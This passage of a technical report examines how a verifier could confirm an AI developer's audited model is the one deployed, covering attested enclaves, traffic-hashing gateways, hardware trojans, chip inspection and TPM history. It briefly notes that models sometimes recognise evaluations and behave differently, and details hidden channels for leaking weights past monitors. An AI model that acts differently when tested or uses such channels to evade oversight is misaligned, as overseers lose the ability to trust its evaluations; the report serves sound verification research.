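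1. Preparation, which is optional. A sends its encrypted model, M, to an enclave that compresses it into a smaller version, M′. The enclave signs H(M) and H(M′) together, returns M′ to A in encrypted form, and publishes the attestation in a public log. Outsiders then have evidence that M′ came from M without seeing either.
2. Audit. A sends M′ to a second enclave, and B sends its test code and questions, all encrypted. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model and the test code from interfering with the enclave's other software. It then publishes a single result, R, with an attestation that covers the hashes of the model and the test.
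3. Use. A third enclave downloads the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its own. A loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match. For each prompt *p* and answer *x*, the enclave signs H(M), *p*, *x* and R together, so the user has evidence that a model with score R wrote this answer.

B's test so far corresponds to the second step. The third step would connect it to A's customers.

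### What the prototype achieved

The team built the system on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's enclave technology, which could run the model only on a CPU. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, compressed from 16 bits per weight to 4. One of their tests was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

| | Enclave, CPU, 4-bit model | No enclave, CPU, 4-bit model | No enclave, GPU, 16-bit model |
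|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The compressed model scored about the same outside the enclave, so the enclave did not cause the 7.5-point gap between the first and last columns. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to lower precision and a difference in context length. Some of the lost points came from answers that the marking program couldn't read. Excluding those answers, the model scored 57.4% in the enclave.

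The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure is for a CPU outside the enclave. At the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of this difference comes from using a CPU for work that suits a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with a confidential mode to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and Asad and Grunseid later measured a far smaller overhead on such GPUs. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason for A to refuse.

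### What the design leaves out

Schnabl and colleagues say their protocols omit replay prevention and key rotation, which a real system would need. Without a nonce in the third step, a user could accept an old attestation and encrypt a prompt with a key that has since leaked. The audit result is different because it concerns a computation that has already finished. Imamura argues that an audit certificate needs no nonce and that users can rely on it until the manufacturer revokes the firmware version behind it, after which someone must rerun the audit.

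The pseudocode for the audit step has a more serious gap. Its attestation covers the hashes of the model and the test but not the result, R, although the paper's text includes it. In a system built from the pseudocode, A could publish a different R beside a genuine attestation. B's final report avoids this because the chip signs a hash that includes the 71%.

A developer can also run many audits and show only the favourable ones, as Imamura points out. If A's model answers with some randomness, its score on 1,000 questions will typically vary by about 1.4 points from run to run, and the best of ten runs would be about two points above the average. B can prevent this by releasing the key to its questions once and treating any restart as a new test with new questions.

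The prototype also requires everyone to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating each step on enclaves from several vendors, so that a verifier can choose which vendor to trust. They acknowledge that one broken enclave would then be enough to leak A's weights or B's questions. Imamura recommends a neutral host because of TEE.fail, which appeared after the prototype.

### Whether A uses this model

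A could pass B's test with one model and serve its customers another. *IMMACULATE* (2026) notes that providers can save money by substituting a heavily compressed model or a distilled one (a smaller model trained to imitate the original). The model's name is little help in detecting a switch. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times. The paper also examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on offer was the one that had undergone the safety evaluation.

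The third step of Attestable Audits would close this gap, but the large providers don't offer anything like it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon ran its model service in enclaves that customers could attest, or issued a certificate with each answer. Ansari attributes the lack of attestable enclaves to product decisions rather than missing technology, which is plausible given that Apple and Meta already attest AI servers to users' phones. Ansari rates certificates for each answer as still needing research.

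A would need to attest every server that answers customers, and the customers' software would have to refuse any server with a different weight hash. If only B checked, A could keep a few servers with the attested weights for B and send everyone else to servers with different weights.

None of this would reveal a stronger model that A keeps for its own researchers. If B is testing for dangerous abilities, A has a reason to submit a weaker model, and that model's hash will match. To find such a hidden model, B would need A to declare every model above an agreed size, with a hash of each, and would need inspectors who can compare the list with A's training records. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes attesting properties of models and datasets during training as well as use. This could help inspectors match a declared model to its training run, but it would not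 reveal an undeclared run.

### Compressed copies

Companies often serve a compressed version of a model because it is cheaper to run. Compression changes the hash, so B can't use the hash to tell how similar the two files are. The preparation step of Attestable Audits proves that M′ came from M, but not that the two models behave alike.

In a separate comparison, Schnabl and colleagues found that the 4-bit version of Llama got 56.2% of its readable MMLU answers right and the 8-bit version 57.5%. They also counted toxic replies to 500 prompts and found 10 from a 2-bit version, 12 from the 4-bit version and 11 from the 8-bit version. They suggest that compression may hardly affect toxicity. But chance can easily change counts this small by three, so the test would probably have missed a rise from 11 to 15.

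B should test the version that customers receive. If A serves several versions, each needs its own hash and score, though B could run the whole test on one and a random sample of the questions on the others.

### Prompts, filters and tools

The weights are only one part of what a customer uses. Abraham and Bucknall list other parts that a provider can change without altering the weights or telling anyone, and any of these changes could affect the score.

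| Part | What A could do with it | What B can require |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation) | Tell the model to avoid certain subjects | The same text in the test and in use, with its hash in both reports |
| Filters that block some requests or answers | Hide an ability in the test that A's staff can use with the filters off | A second test with the filters off |
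| Tools and document search | Give the model abilities in use that it lacked in the test | The same list of tools, and attestation of any tool that runs on another machine |
| Routing and limits on thinking time | Send hard questions to another model, or let the model work on them for longer | Fixed rules in measured code |

An adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour, needs the same treatment, because the hash of the main weight file doesn't cover it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) covers the base weights and the adapter in one attestation, and a second attestation ties the system prompt, input and output to the first. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a funding agency signs a list of approved hashes for the model, scoring rules, prompt template and software, and puts it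 in a public log before the evaluations begin. A and B could sign such a list together. Each attested server would then report the hash of the whole list, and any difference between the test and ordinary use would show up as a mismatch.

### Copies that A trains further

A hash identifies a file but doesn't limit what people do with copies of it. The day after the test, A could copy the weights to another server and train the copy on the abilities that B had found weak. The tested file would keep its hash, and A would never show B the new file.

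Controlling the weights' decryption key would help. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a service that gives the key only to an enclave running approved code, so that a customer can run the owner's model without being able to copy it. But here the owner is the party under inspection and probably already has an unencrypted copy.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention an arrangement that would suit B better, although they intend it as a defence against theft. The owner trains the model inside an enclave, and the finished weights leave it only in encrypted form, so even the owner can't read them. If A and B jointly ran the key service, its log would record each time a machine decrypted the weights, and the service could withhold the keys from any training program. This works only if it is in place before training starts, because no report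 can prove that A deleted an unencrypted copy it once had.

### Different behaviour in the test

The same weights with the same prompt can still behave differently in a test, because AI models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by taking real conversations between users and an earlier model, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply. The new model recognised these as tests far less often than it recognised ordinary evaluations.

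The researchers then compared their predictions with what happened after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 84% of the time. For banned content, such as sexual material, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for an older test made of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, the method did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It also underestimated one misbehaviour, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools responded.

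B can borrow the idea by placing its questions inside realistic conversations. Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chats also gave useful, though weaker, predictions, so B wouldn't need A's customer records. But they measured how often models misbehave, while B is measuring what a model can do. If A has trained its model to do badly whenever a certain kind of question appears, realistic conversations won't reveal that.

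### What no set of reports can show

An agreement between A's and B's countries might ban certain training runs. B would then need to know that A had run nothing undeclared. No number of attestation reports can establish this, because each report is evidence only about the machine that signed it. If A leaves out a machine that B doesn't know exists, B won't know to expect a report from it.

Known machines also have gaps between reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests accounting for them in chip-hours. A keeps a register of what its chips did, B checks the entries, and A then shows that too few hours remain for a banned run. Suppose A has 10,000 GPUs, which provide 7.2 million GPU-hours in 30 days, and B has verified 6.9 million of them. If a banned run needs a million GPU-hours, the remaining 300,000 are not enough. At that rate, though,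 A would have 1.2 million unverified hours after four months, which is enough. B must therefore apply its limit on unverified hours to the whole period over which A could spread a run, and lower it when better algorithms reduce the hours a run needs. The paper warns that rerunning some of the declared work requires a data centre that both sides trust, which it calls a tall order.

### Hashing the traffic at the boundary

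Cankaya and colleagues propose recording everything that crosses the data centre's boundary instead of asking each machine what it did. Their design works as follows:

1. A gateway device sits on every network line between the data centre and the outside world.
2. The gateway overwrites spare fields in each packet and sends packets out on a fixed schedule, because A could otherwise hide messages in those fields or in the timing.
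3. A processor that B trusts hashes the contents of the traffic, and only the hashes go to B. A glass splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre without any electronics, gives A a copy of whatever B receives.
4. A stores the original data and a record of the work that produced it.
5. B picks hashes at random. For each one, A sends the stored data to a separate guarded facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the result has the same hash.

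The sampling works as in the recomputation check, but the evidence no longer depends on A's enclaves or on keys that A might have extracted. If A sent out the results of an undeclared job, B would hold a hash that no declared job could reproduce. The facility could also hash the weights it uses for each rerun. If that hash matches the hash of the weights that scored 71%, and the rerun reproduces an answer that a customer received, B has good evidence that A served the tested model.

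For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that A would have to store at most about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. A also has to prevent B from guessing the traffic from the hashes. If each hash covered a single token, B could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the one that matches, so each hash has to cover a longer stretch of text.

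The design assumes that data can leave only through the gateway and that somebody physically monitors the site. A radio transmitter, a signal on the power line or a person carrying out a disk would defeat it. The gateway also leaves some hidden channels open, with very different capacities.

| Hidden channel | Capacity in a data centre with 200,000 GPUs | Time to send a one-megabyte file |
|---|---|---|
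| Choosing between tokens that would both pass the rerun | About 40 million bits a second | 0.2 seconds |
| Faking hardware failures at chosen moments | About 1,250 bits a day | About 18 years |

The first figure is a worst case, with every GPU busy and A controlling every output. Even so, A could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. If reruns matched exactly, A could send almost nothing through this channel, so deterministic software matters even more here than in B's test.

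Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway for data centres that answer customers' requests, and nobody has built one yet. It is meant to stop A from getting the results of secret work out, but not from doing the work. A could train a banned model and leave it on the data centre's disks until the agreement expired. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore also proposes taps on the links between servers, which would record random samples of the traffic to compare with the work A declared. Such taps might also confirm that particular data, such as the declared weights or random numbers supplied by B, fills most of the cluster's memory at a given moment, leaving A little room for another model.

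This applies only to data centres that B knows about. Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared ones out of scope. To find them, B would have to compare the number of chips that manufacturers sold to A's country with the number that inspectors have counted, and look for sites not on A's list that use as much electricity as a data centre.

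## Judging the hardware beneath the root of trust

All of B's checks on the report depend on the chips in A's server working as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA designed them. The report can't show that they do, because the chip uses its own circuits to measure software, store its key and sign the report. If someone altered those circuits before the chip reached A, the chip could measure the agreed test program correctly and still let the host read B's questions.

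### Why a chip can't vouch for its own silicon

A chip can only measure what it can read, such as files, settings and firmware, and it can't read the arrangement of its own transistors. A manufacturer could store a description of the layout on the chip and have the chip sign it, but an altered chip could sign the same description.

The earliest firmware has a similar problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that it in effect attests to itself, so a malicious version might hide its faults. To rule that out, inspectors may have to strip layers off the chip and use a microscope to read the memory that stores the firmware. They would also have to confirm that the security circuit controls the rest of the chip, because a sound circuit, even one with a public design, could be a decoy.

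### Counterfeits, added parts, copied keys and trojans

A crude counterfeit is the easiest to catch because it has no manufacturer-certified key, so it can't sign a valid report. B can also catch a cheaper genuine chip labelled as a more expensive one by reading the certificates, since AMD's name the product and NVIDIA's chain includes a certificate for the GPU model. A more sophisticated fake could pass B's requests to a genuine chip elsewhere, and B would need the defences against relay attacks to notice.

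Counterfeit chips have reached sensitive equipment before. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) cites the chip broker VisionTech, which faced charges in 2010 of selling fake chips. Many were destined for high-speed train brakes, F-16 radar systems and ballistic missile controls. They weren't AI chips, and VisionTech wasn't charged with sabotage.

Someone can also add a part to the board around a genuine chip, as in the DDRop attack. The chip's key stays valid because the chip measures firmware, not the board. B can look for added parts without destroying anything by comparing photographs and X-rays of A's boards with those of boards B bought itself.

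A copied key is harder to find, because the chip looks no different. Attackers extract keys from chips already in use, but copies may also exist from the start. *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains by the blockchain research company Flashbots, explains that manufacturers often generate the key on equipment outside the chip and then write it in, so whoever runs the equipment can keep a copy. Flashbots proposes that each chip generate its own key from electrical noise, perhaps only when it reaches its operator, so that nobody who handled it earlier had a key to copy. For A's server, both sides should watch this happen and record the public key, because A could otherwise register a key generated on an ordinary computer.

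A hardware trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture. The altered chip still has its genuine key and certificate, so its attestation reports are valid.

| Problem | What the certified key reveals | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit without a certified key | The signature fails | A speed test |
| Cheaper chip with a false label | The certificate names the real product | A speed test |
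| Counterfeit that forwards requests to a genuine chip | Nothing by itself | A tie between the signing chip and the session doing the work |
| Added part on the board | Nothing | Photographs, X-rays or opening the server |
| Copied key | Nothing | Records of who generated the key, and where |
| Hardware trojan | Nothing | Taking chips apart, or overseeing their manufacture |

Becker and colleagues wrote in early 2014 that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. Flashbots thinks undetected malicious hardware is probably in use today, but this is an inference from other cases of hardware that worked against its users, not a finding. The experiments below used research designs and older types of chip, so they show what an attacker could do but are not evidence that anyone has altered an AI chip.

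### A trojan that leaves the wiring unchanged

Chipmakers add small amounts of other elements to silicon to make transistors work, a step called doping. Becker and colleagues showed that changing the doping of a few transistors can fix a logic gate's output at 1, whatever its input. The gate's wiring stays as designed, so the chip will look correct to an inspector who compares photographs of the wiring with the plans.

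Becker (2013) presented the method at a conference on cryptographic hardware, with a random number generator as the main target. The team used a design derived from the generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. It holds two secret 128-bit values, *K* and *c*, which it refreshes from electrical noise. For each output, it adds 1 to *c* and encrypts the result with the standard cipher AES:

r = AES_K(c)

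Nobody can predict *r* without knowing *K* and *c*. The trojan fixes most of their bits at values the attacker knows, leaving only *n* unpredictable bits, where the attacker chooses *n*. The outputs still look random to anyone without the key because AES hides the pattern. The altered generator passed its built-in self-test and the statistical tests of NIST, the US standards agency.

Suppose the CPU in A's server had this trojan with *n* = 32. The enclave's secret number *y*, which protects its connection to B, would then be one of about 4.3 billion candidates. Someone who knew the fixed bits could compute g^*y* for each candidate and compare it with the value the enclave sent. At a million candidates a second, this would take at most 72 minutes. They could then read B's questions, even though B's checks of the nonce, exporter and signature had all passed.

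The team also altered a cipher circuit designed not to leak its key through its power use, making it leak the key through a hidden channel. Becker and colleagues thought a special laboratory set-up might eventually detect doping changes, but checking millions of small transistors this way seemed impractical to them.

### Looking for changed cells under a microscope

An attacker at a chip factory could instead swap or add standard cells, ready-made blocks of transistors that perform simple operations such as AND and NOT. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well inspectors could find such changes on four generations of chip. Each generation is named by a size in nanometres, and smaller sizes are newer.

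The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so one team altered the design files. It made ten changes at random positions in each chip's files, which made the chip appear to have four added and six replaced cells. Without knowing what to look for or where, the other team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the design files.

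| Generation | Cells examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The inspectors found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that one speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. The researchers expected a clean room, better microscopes and machine learning to improve the detection rate.

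### Cells that look alike but do opposite things

Better images would help only if the cells look different. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues checked this in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), using the 2023 images. They compared the positions of vias, small vertical contacts that appear as bright dots from the back of the chip. For each type of cell, they combined 50 examples into one pattern, which removed most of the dust and noise. They then scored the similarity of each pair of cell types as the share of their vias that line up. In one pair, 12 of 16 vias lined up, for a score of 0.75.

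Five pairs with different functions scored a perfect 1 on the 28 nm chip, as did one pair each on the 90 nm and 40 nm chips. The closest pair on the 65 nm chip scored 0.97. Most of the lookalikes were opposites, such as a buffer, which passes its input along, and an inverter, which flips it. Dorschel and colleagues call these pairs "invisible inversions" and expect newer generations to have more of them, a forecast based on only one chip at each size. If it's right, it matters for A's server, because NVIDIA's H100 is made on a process several generations newer than 28 nm.

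Their method found all 40 of the 2023 changes, including the three that the original inspectors missed. However, the red team picked its changes at random, whereas a knowledgeable attacker would pick a replacement that looks like the original.

To show what such an attacker could do, Dorschel and colleagues altered the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made the check that decides whether a program may use protected resources always pass. Neither change required moving any wires. They simulated the altered designs but did not manufacture them. A comparable change to a server CPU could remove the barrier between the hypervisor and an enclave while the chip continued to sign valid reports.

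A tester would discover that trojan as soon as they tried a forbidden operation and it worked. A trojan that stayed dormant until it received a secret signal would be harder to find, but would need many more swaps.

Chip designers can avoid the problem with little effect on a chip's area, timing or power. Dorschel and colleagues set their design software not to use the nine cell types in the five 28 nm pairs. This increased the chip's area by 0.013% and affected timing and power by less than 0.05%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Designers have to exclude the cells before manufacture, so this can't help with GPUs that A already owns. It also doesn't stop dopant trojans. Some microscope techniques can show doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect good images of a whole chip to be costly.

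### Testing a chip without destroying it

B could run programs on a chip and look for wrong behaviour, but a trojan can stay inactive until it receives a trigger that ordinary tests never produce. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, testing every possible value at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

*COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search to rare events inside the processor, which trojan designers tend to use as triggers. It lists the events that seldom happen in a processor with a public design, then has a language model write programs that cause them. On two other processors, these programs triggered more than 80% of the rarest 5% of events. The method's main attraction for B is that it doesn't need a chip known to be clean. But the paper tests only small open-source processors, and B would need a public design close enough to A's CPUs or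 GPUs to learn the rare events from.

Another option is to compare chips' power use, but according to Becker and colleagues, this typically detects only trojans that make up at least about a ten-thousandth of the chip. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a trojan of that size would have eight million. The trojans in the doping and lookalike experiments involved only a few cells or transistors.

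### What to compare the chip with

Microscope images are useful only if inspectors know what the chip should look like. The 2023 inspectors had the design files, but B doesn't have the layouts of Intel, AMD or NVIDIA chips. Flashbots explains that several companies own parts of a modern chip's design, and that chip factories keep their cell libraries secret. When Flashbots wrote, the most advanced factory process with an open library was 130 nm.

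Without a layout, B can compare A's chips with chips of the same model that it bought independently. This could reveal a change to A's batch, but it would miss a trojan present in every chip of that model.

Which trojans B should worry about depends on who could have inserted them. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk mainly in the early stages, design and manufacture. A doesn't make chips, so it would need help from a designer, a factory or someone who handled the chips before delivery. If A's government has influence over the designer, B can't rely on comparing A's chips with others, because they may all have the same trojan. If B's government has that influence, A has to worry that its GPUs leak its weights.

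*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers the case where the verifier distrusts the chip's designer. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chip matches the disclosed layout, that the layout matches the disclosed design, and that the design has no backdoor. To check the chip against the layout, they would remove its layers one by one and scan each with an electron microscope. The industry already does this to investigate faulty chips and patent disputes. The paper describes most of these steps as technically challenging and lists checking a scanned layout against a design as an open research problem.

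They also suggest two ways to speed up the scanning. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so inspectors could take 100 copies, strip each down to a different layer and scan them all at once. Or they could scan only the part that matters most, such as the security module. Both approaches would save time, but the first destroys more chips and the second leaves the rest of each chip unexamined.

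### Taking a random sample apart

Removing layers destroys a chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Suppose A has 10,000 GPUs, 1% of them are altered, and B takes apart 300 that it picks at random. By the same formula as in the recomputation check, the chance of drawing at least one altered chip is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If imaging spots an altered chip only nine times in ten, the chance that a given draw exposes the alteration falls from 1% to 0.9%, and the result becomes

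1 − 0.991³⁰⁰ ≈ 93%.

The 93% figure applies only if imaging misses chips by accident, because of dust or a blurred image. An inversion that imaging can't detect would look correct on all 300 chips.

| How well imaging works | Chance that B finds the alteration |
|---|---|
| Spots every altered chip | 95% |
| Spots nine in ten | 93% |
| Spots half, the 2023 rate for replaced cells at 28 nm | 78% |
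| Can't distinguish the altered cells from the intended ones | 0% |

A sample of 300 H100s would cost $9 million at $30,000 each, a 2023 price that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses. Microscope time is the bigger problem. The 2023 team needed about 37 hours for each square millimetre at 28 nm. An H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so scanning one would take a microscope about three and a half years, and scanning all 300 would take more than 1,000 microscope-years. That covers only the lowest layer, and the H100's smaller features would probably need slower scans. Faster microscopes would help, but B would probably still have to limit the scans to the security circuits. If these took up one square millimetre of each chip, ten microscopes could scan them on all 300 chips in about seven weeks.

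The sample would probably miss an alteration confined to a few chips. If A had altered only the eight GPUs in one server, a sample of 300 would have about a 22% chance of including at least one of them. To raise that chance to 95%, B would have to destroy about 3,100 chips, worth $93 million.

For its own test, B can avoid most of this problem by choosing the GPUs at random too. Suppose A brings all 10,000 to a site that both sides guard, B takes some apart, and B then draws eight of the others for the test server. If A has altered only eight of the 10,000, the chance that at least one of them ends up in the server is about 0.6%. For an even chance, A would have to alter about 830. Taking apart a sample of 50 chips, worth $1.5 million, would then expose the alteration about 98% of the time, even if imaging misses one altered chip in ten.

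The draw must be unpredictable to both sides. Each side can pick a random number, send the other side the number's hash, and reveal the number only after both hashes have arrived. The sum of the two numbers determines which chips to take. Both sides also have to record every chip's identifier before the draw, so that A can't swap chips afterwards.

Random selection doesn't help when B monitors a whole data centre, because A decides which chips do which work. A could send all its undeclared jobs to the few altered chips.

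### Overseeing manufacture

Inspectors could also watch the chips being made. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes this for devices that would enforce an international agreement on AI chips. An international body would lock the factory's machines to one approved design, and its representative would have to authorise any change. Finished chips would go to randomly chosen testing sites, and inspectors would fully image a random sample of the chips.

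To get past these steps, an attacker would have to compromise several machines without the overseers noticing, alter particular batches, and rig the random routing so that those chips reached a testing site it controlled. Even then, the attack would fail if the final sample included an altered chip and imaging revealed the change. This is much harder than bribing one factory employee. But a trojan in the approved design would pass every step, and the scheme can't cover chips that left the factory before it began.

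*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available defences from design to manufacture and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. It also proposes neutral bodies to do the checking and ways to share manufacturing data without revealing trade secrets.

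The strictest checks on A's server should go to the circuits that store keys, sign reports and separate the enclave from the host. B can defend against trojans in the GPU's arithmetic units another way, by recomputing a sample of answers on chips from a different supplier. If the results match, a trojan could have falsified those answers only if the other supplier's chips also had a trojan that produced the same false answers.

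Recomputation can't show whether a trojan leaked B's questions. A leak would come too late to improve A's model for this test, because A had to give B the hash of its weights before B released the questions. But B shouldn't reuse those questions in later tests.

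## What TPM attestation shows about running such checks for years

B's test lasts 40 hours, but an agreement between two countries might need such checks to work for ten years or more. GPU enclaves are too new to show how attestation holds up for that long. The best evidence comes from the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the small security chip used for the earliest attestations, which has recorded boot measurements in PCs since the 2000s.

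### The original hope

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body formed in 2003, wrote the TPM standard. As the PC starts, the firmware extends one of the TPM's registers with the hash of the boot loader (the program that loads the operating system), and the boot loader does the same for the kernel. The TPM can sign the register values and a nonce, much as an enclave's chip signs a report. It can also seal a secret, releasing it only while the registers hold particular values. Unlike an enclave, a TPM doesn't shield running software.

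Supporters hoped that any computer could use TPM attestation to prove to any other what software it was running. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) describes the aim as giving ordinary computers some of the assurance of closed systems such as cash machines and game consoles, whose makers control everything that runs on them. Critics saw the same ability as a threat. *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (Sadeghi and Stüble, 2004) warns that content companies and large operating system vendors could together shut out Linux. A software company could also seal documents so that rival programs couldn't open them.

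### The uses that lasted

Disk encryption became the most common use of the TPM. Microsoft's BitLocker has used the chip since 2006. As the Linux security developer Garrett explained in *A short introduction to TPMs* (2013), the TPM releases the disk's key only if the boot registers match the expected values. If they don't match, the owner must enter a recovery key. This requires no list of good software, because the TPM compares the PC only with its own earlier state, and a false alarm takes the owner a few minutes to resolve.

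Organisations also check their own machines. Some companies require attestation before an employee's computer can join the internal network. *Attestation Security*, part of the manual for the open-source attestation system Keylime, suggests raising an alert if a server starts from an external drive, or releasing the keys to encrypted storage only after a server passes attestation.

Attestation between strangers didn't catch on, and in 2016 Garrett gave three practical reasons. Until shortly before then, most TPMs had no manufacturer's certificate, so anyone could make up a key and use it to sign false hashes. Even a genuine signature might come from a TPM in another computer (the cuckoo attack). Outside tightly controlled settings, nobody knew which hashes were correct. In the abstract of a later talk, Garrett wrote that the early fears about attestation had "largely not been realised".

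A company avoids all three problems on its own machines because it can record each TPM's key when the machine arrives, choose the software, and send someone to look at a machine that fails a check. A doesn't own B's machines, but an agreement could put A in much the same position if inspectors record every chip and both sides choose the software.

### Lists of good values that nobody could keep

Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* (2026) reports that no public database of good TPM measurements has ever existed. A few choices multiply quickly. A fleet with 3 firmware versions, 2 boot loaders, 4 kernels and 3 initial file systems has

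3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72

valid combinations for one model of computer, and 360 for five models. Adding one more kernel adds another 18 combinations per model. The order in which drivers start can also vary between boots of the same machine, and since the extend operation depends on order, the same software can produce different values.

Patches make this worse because, as Haldar and colleagues point out, users may install any subset of them. With 10 optional patches, there are up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of one program, and with 20 there are over a million. A service's list of approved software would always be out of date, and users might put off security patches to avoid failing the check.

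Most organisations now check the boot log instead. After confirming that the log matches the signed registers, the verifier compares each entry with a policy. For the fleet above, the policy needs 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 approved entries for one model, rather than 72 combinations. If each of the five models had its own three firmware versions but shared the other software, the policy would need 24 entries rather than 360 combinations.

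The hash doesn't cover a log entry's written description, so someone can change the description without changing the register. Manufacturers often leave their log formats undocumented. If a single entry is wrong, the verifier can't tell which, so it can't trust any of the entries for that register, as Garrett notes in *Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log*.

Unmitigated Risk describes four ways to judge a machine's measurements. They suit A's servers to different degrees.

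| Method | What the verifier accepts | Upkeep over the years | Use on A's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Listed values only | A new list at every update | Good for the virtual machine, if A and B agree on one image |
| Log check | Any mix of approved entries | New entries, and knowledge of each maker's format | Useful for software that changes more often |
| Signed baseline | Any value signed with a trusted key | A new signature at every update | Safe only if both sides must sign |
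| Identity only | Any software on a known chip | Almost none | No evidence about the test program |

B's task is easier than checking the world's PCs, which run a huge number of firmware and software combinations, because A might have only a few thousand servers of one or two models. If both sides release the firmware, kernel, file system and test program as one image, B has to accept two values during an update, the old and the new. If A could update those four parts separately, B would have to accept up to 2⁴ = 16.

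A register's value can also stay the same because it doesn't depend on the code that ran. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, Amazon's cloud fills two registers with constant values so that it can update its early boot code safely. A customer's check of those registers will pass after every update, but it gives no information about that code. B should find out what each register covers before relying on a match.

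### Attesting properties instead of hashes

In 2004, both groups of critics of hash lists proposed a similar cure: attest to what the software does, not which file it is.

Haldar and colleagues proposed running the program inside a trusted virtual machine like the one that runs Java code. This virtual machine can inspect the program's code and monitor it as it runs, so a verifier can have it check or enforce a rule, such as a ban on arbitrary network connections, and attest to the result. In one of their examples, a server that distributes scientific calculations first has the virtual machine test the accuracy of the remote computer's arithmetic. The team built a prototype with two sample applications. The verifier still has to check the hashes of the virtual machine and everything beneath it, and the method needs portable code like Java's, because ordinary compiled programs don't contain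 enough information about their own structure.

Sadeghi and Stüble would use a third party. It examines a configuration, S, and signs a certificate stating that S has a property, P. In one version of the scheme:

1. The verifier sends P, a nonce and the name of a third party that it trusts.
2. The computer gives its TPM the third party's certificate for (S, P).
3. The TPM checks the certificate's signature and confirms that S matches its own registers.
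4. The TPM signs P and the nonce, without revealing S.

After an update, the user needs a new certificate, but the verifier doesn't have to change anything. A content company also can't reject Linux by name, because it never learns which operating system the computer runs.

Under this scheme the third party keeps the list, which is no shorter because somebody still has to examine every configuration. Sadeghi and Stüble do not cover how to examine one, and they concede that working out a configuration's properties is difficult in practice, if not impossible. A newly discovered bug can also make an existing certificate false, so the third party has to revoke certificates or let them expire quickly.

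The idea could still help A and B. A may not want B to read the program that loads its weights, and a neutral laboratory could certify that the program has no other way to change the answers. B would then be trusting the laboratory instead of its own reviewers, so each side might appoint a laboratory and accept only programs that both laboratories had certified. For the long term, Sadeghi and Stüble suggest code that comes with a proof of its properties that a computer can check. Such a proof is much more realistic for a short marking program than for an operating system.

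### A flaw in a whole family of chips

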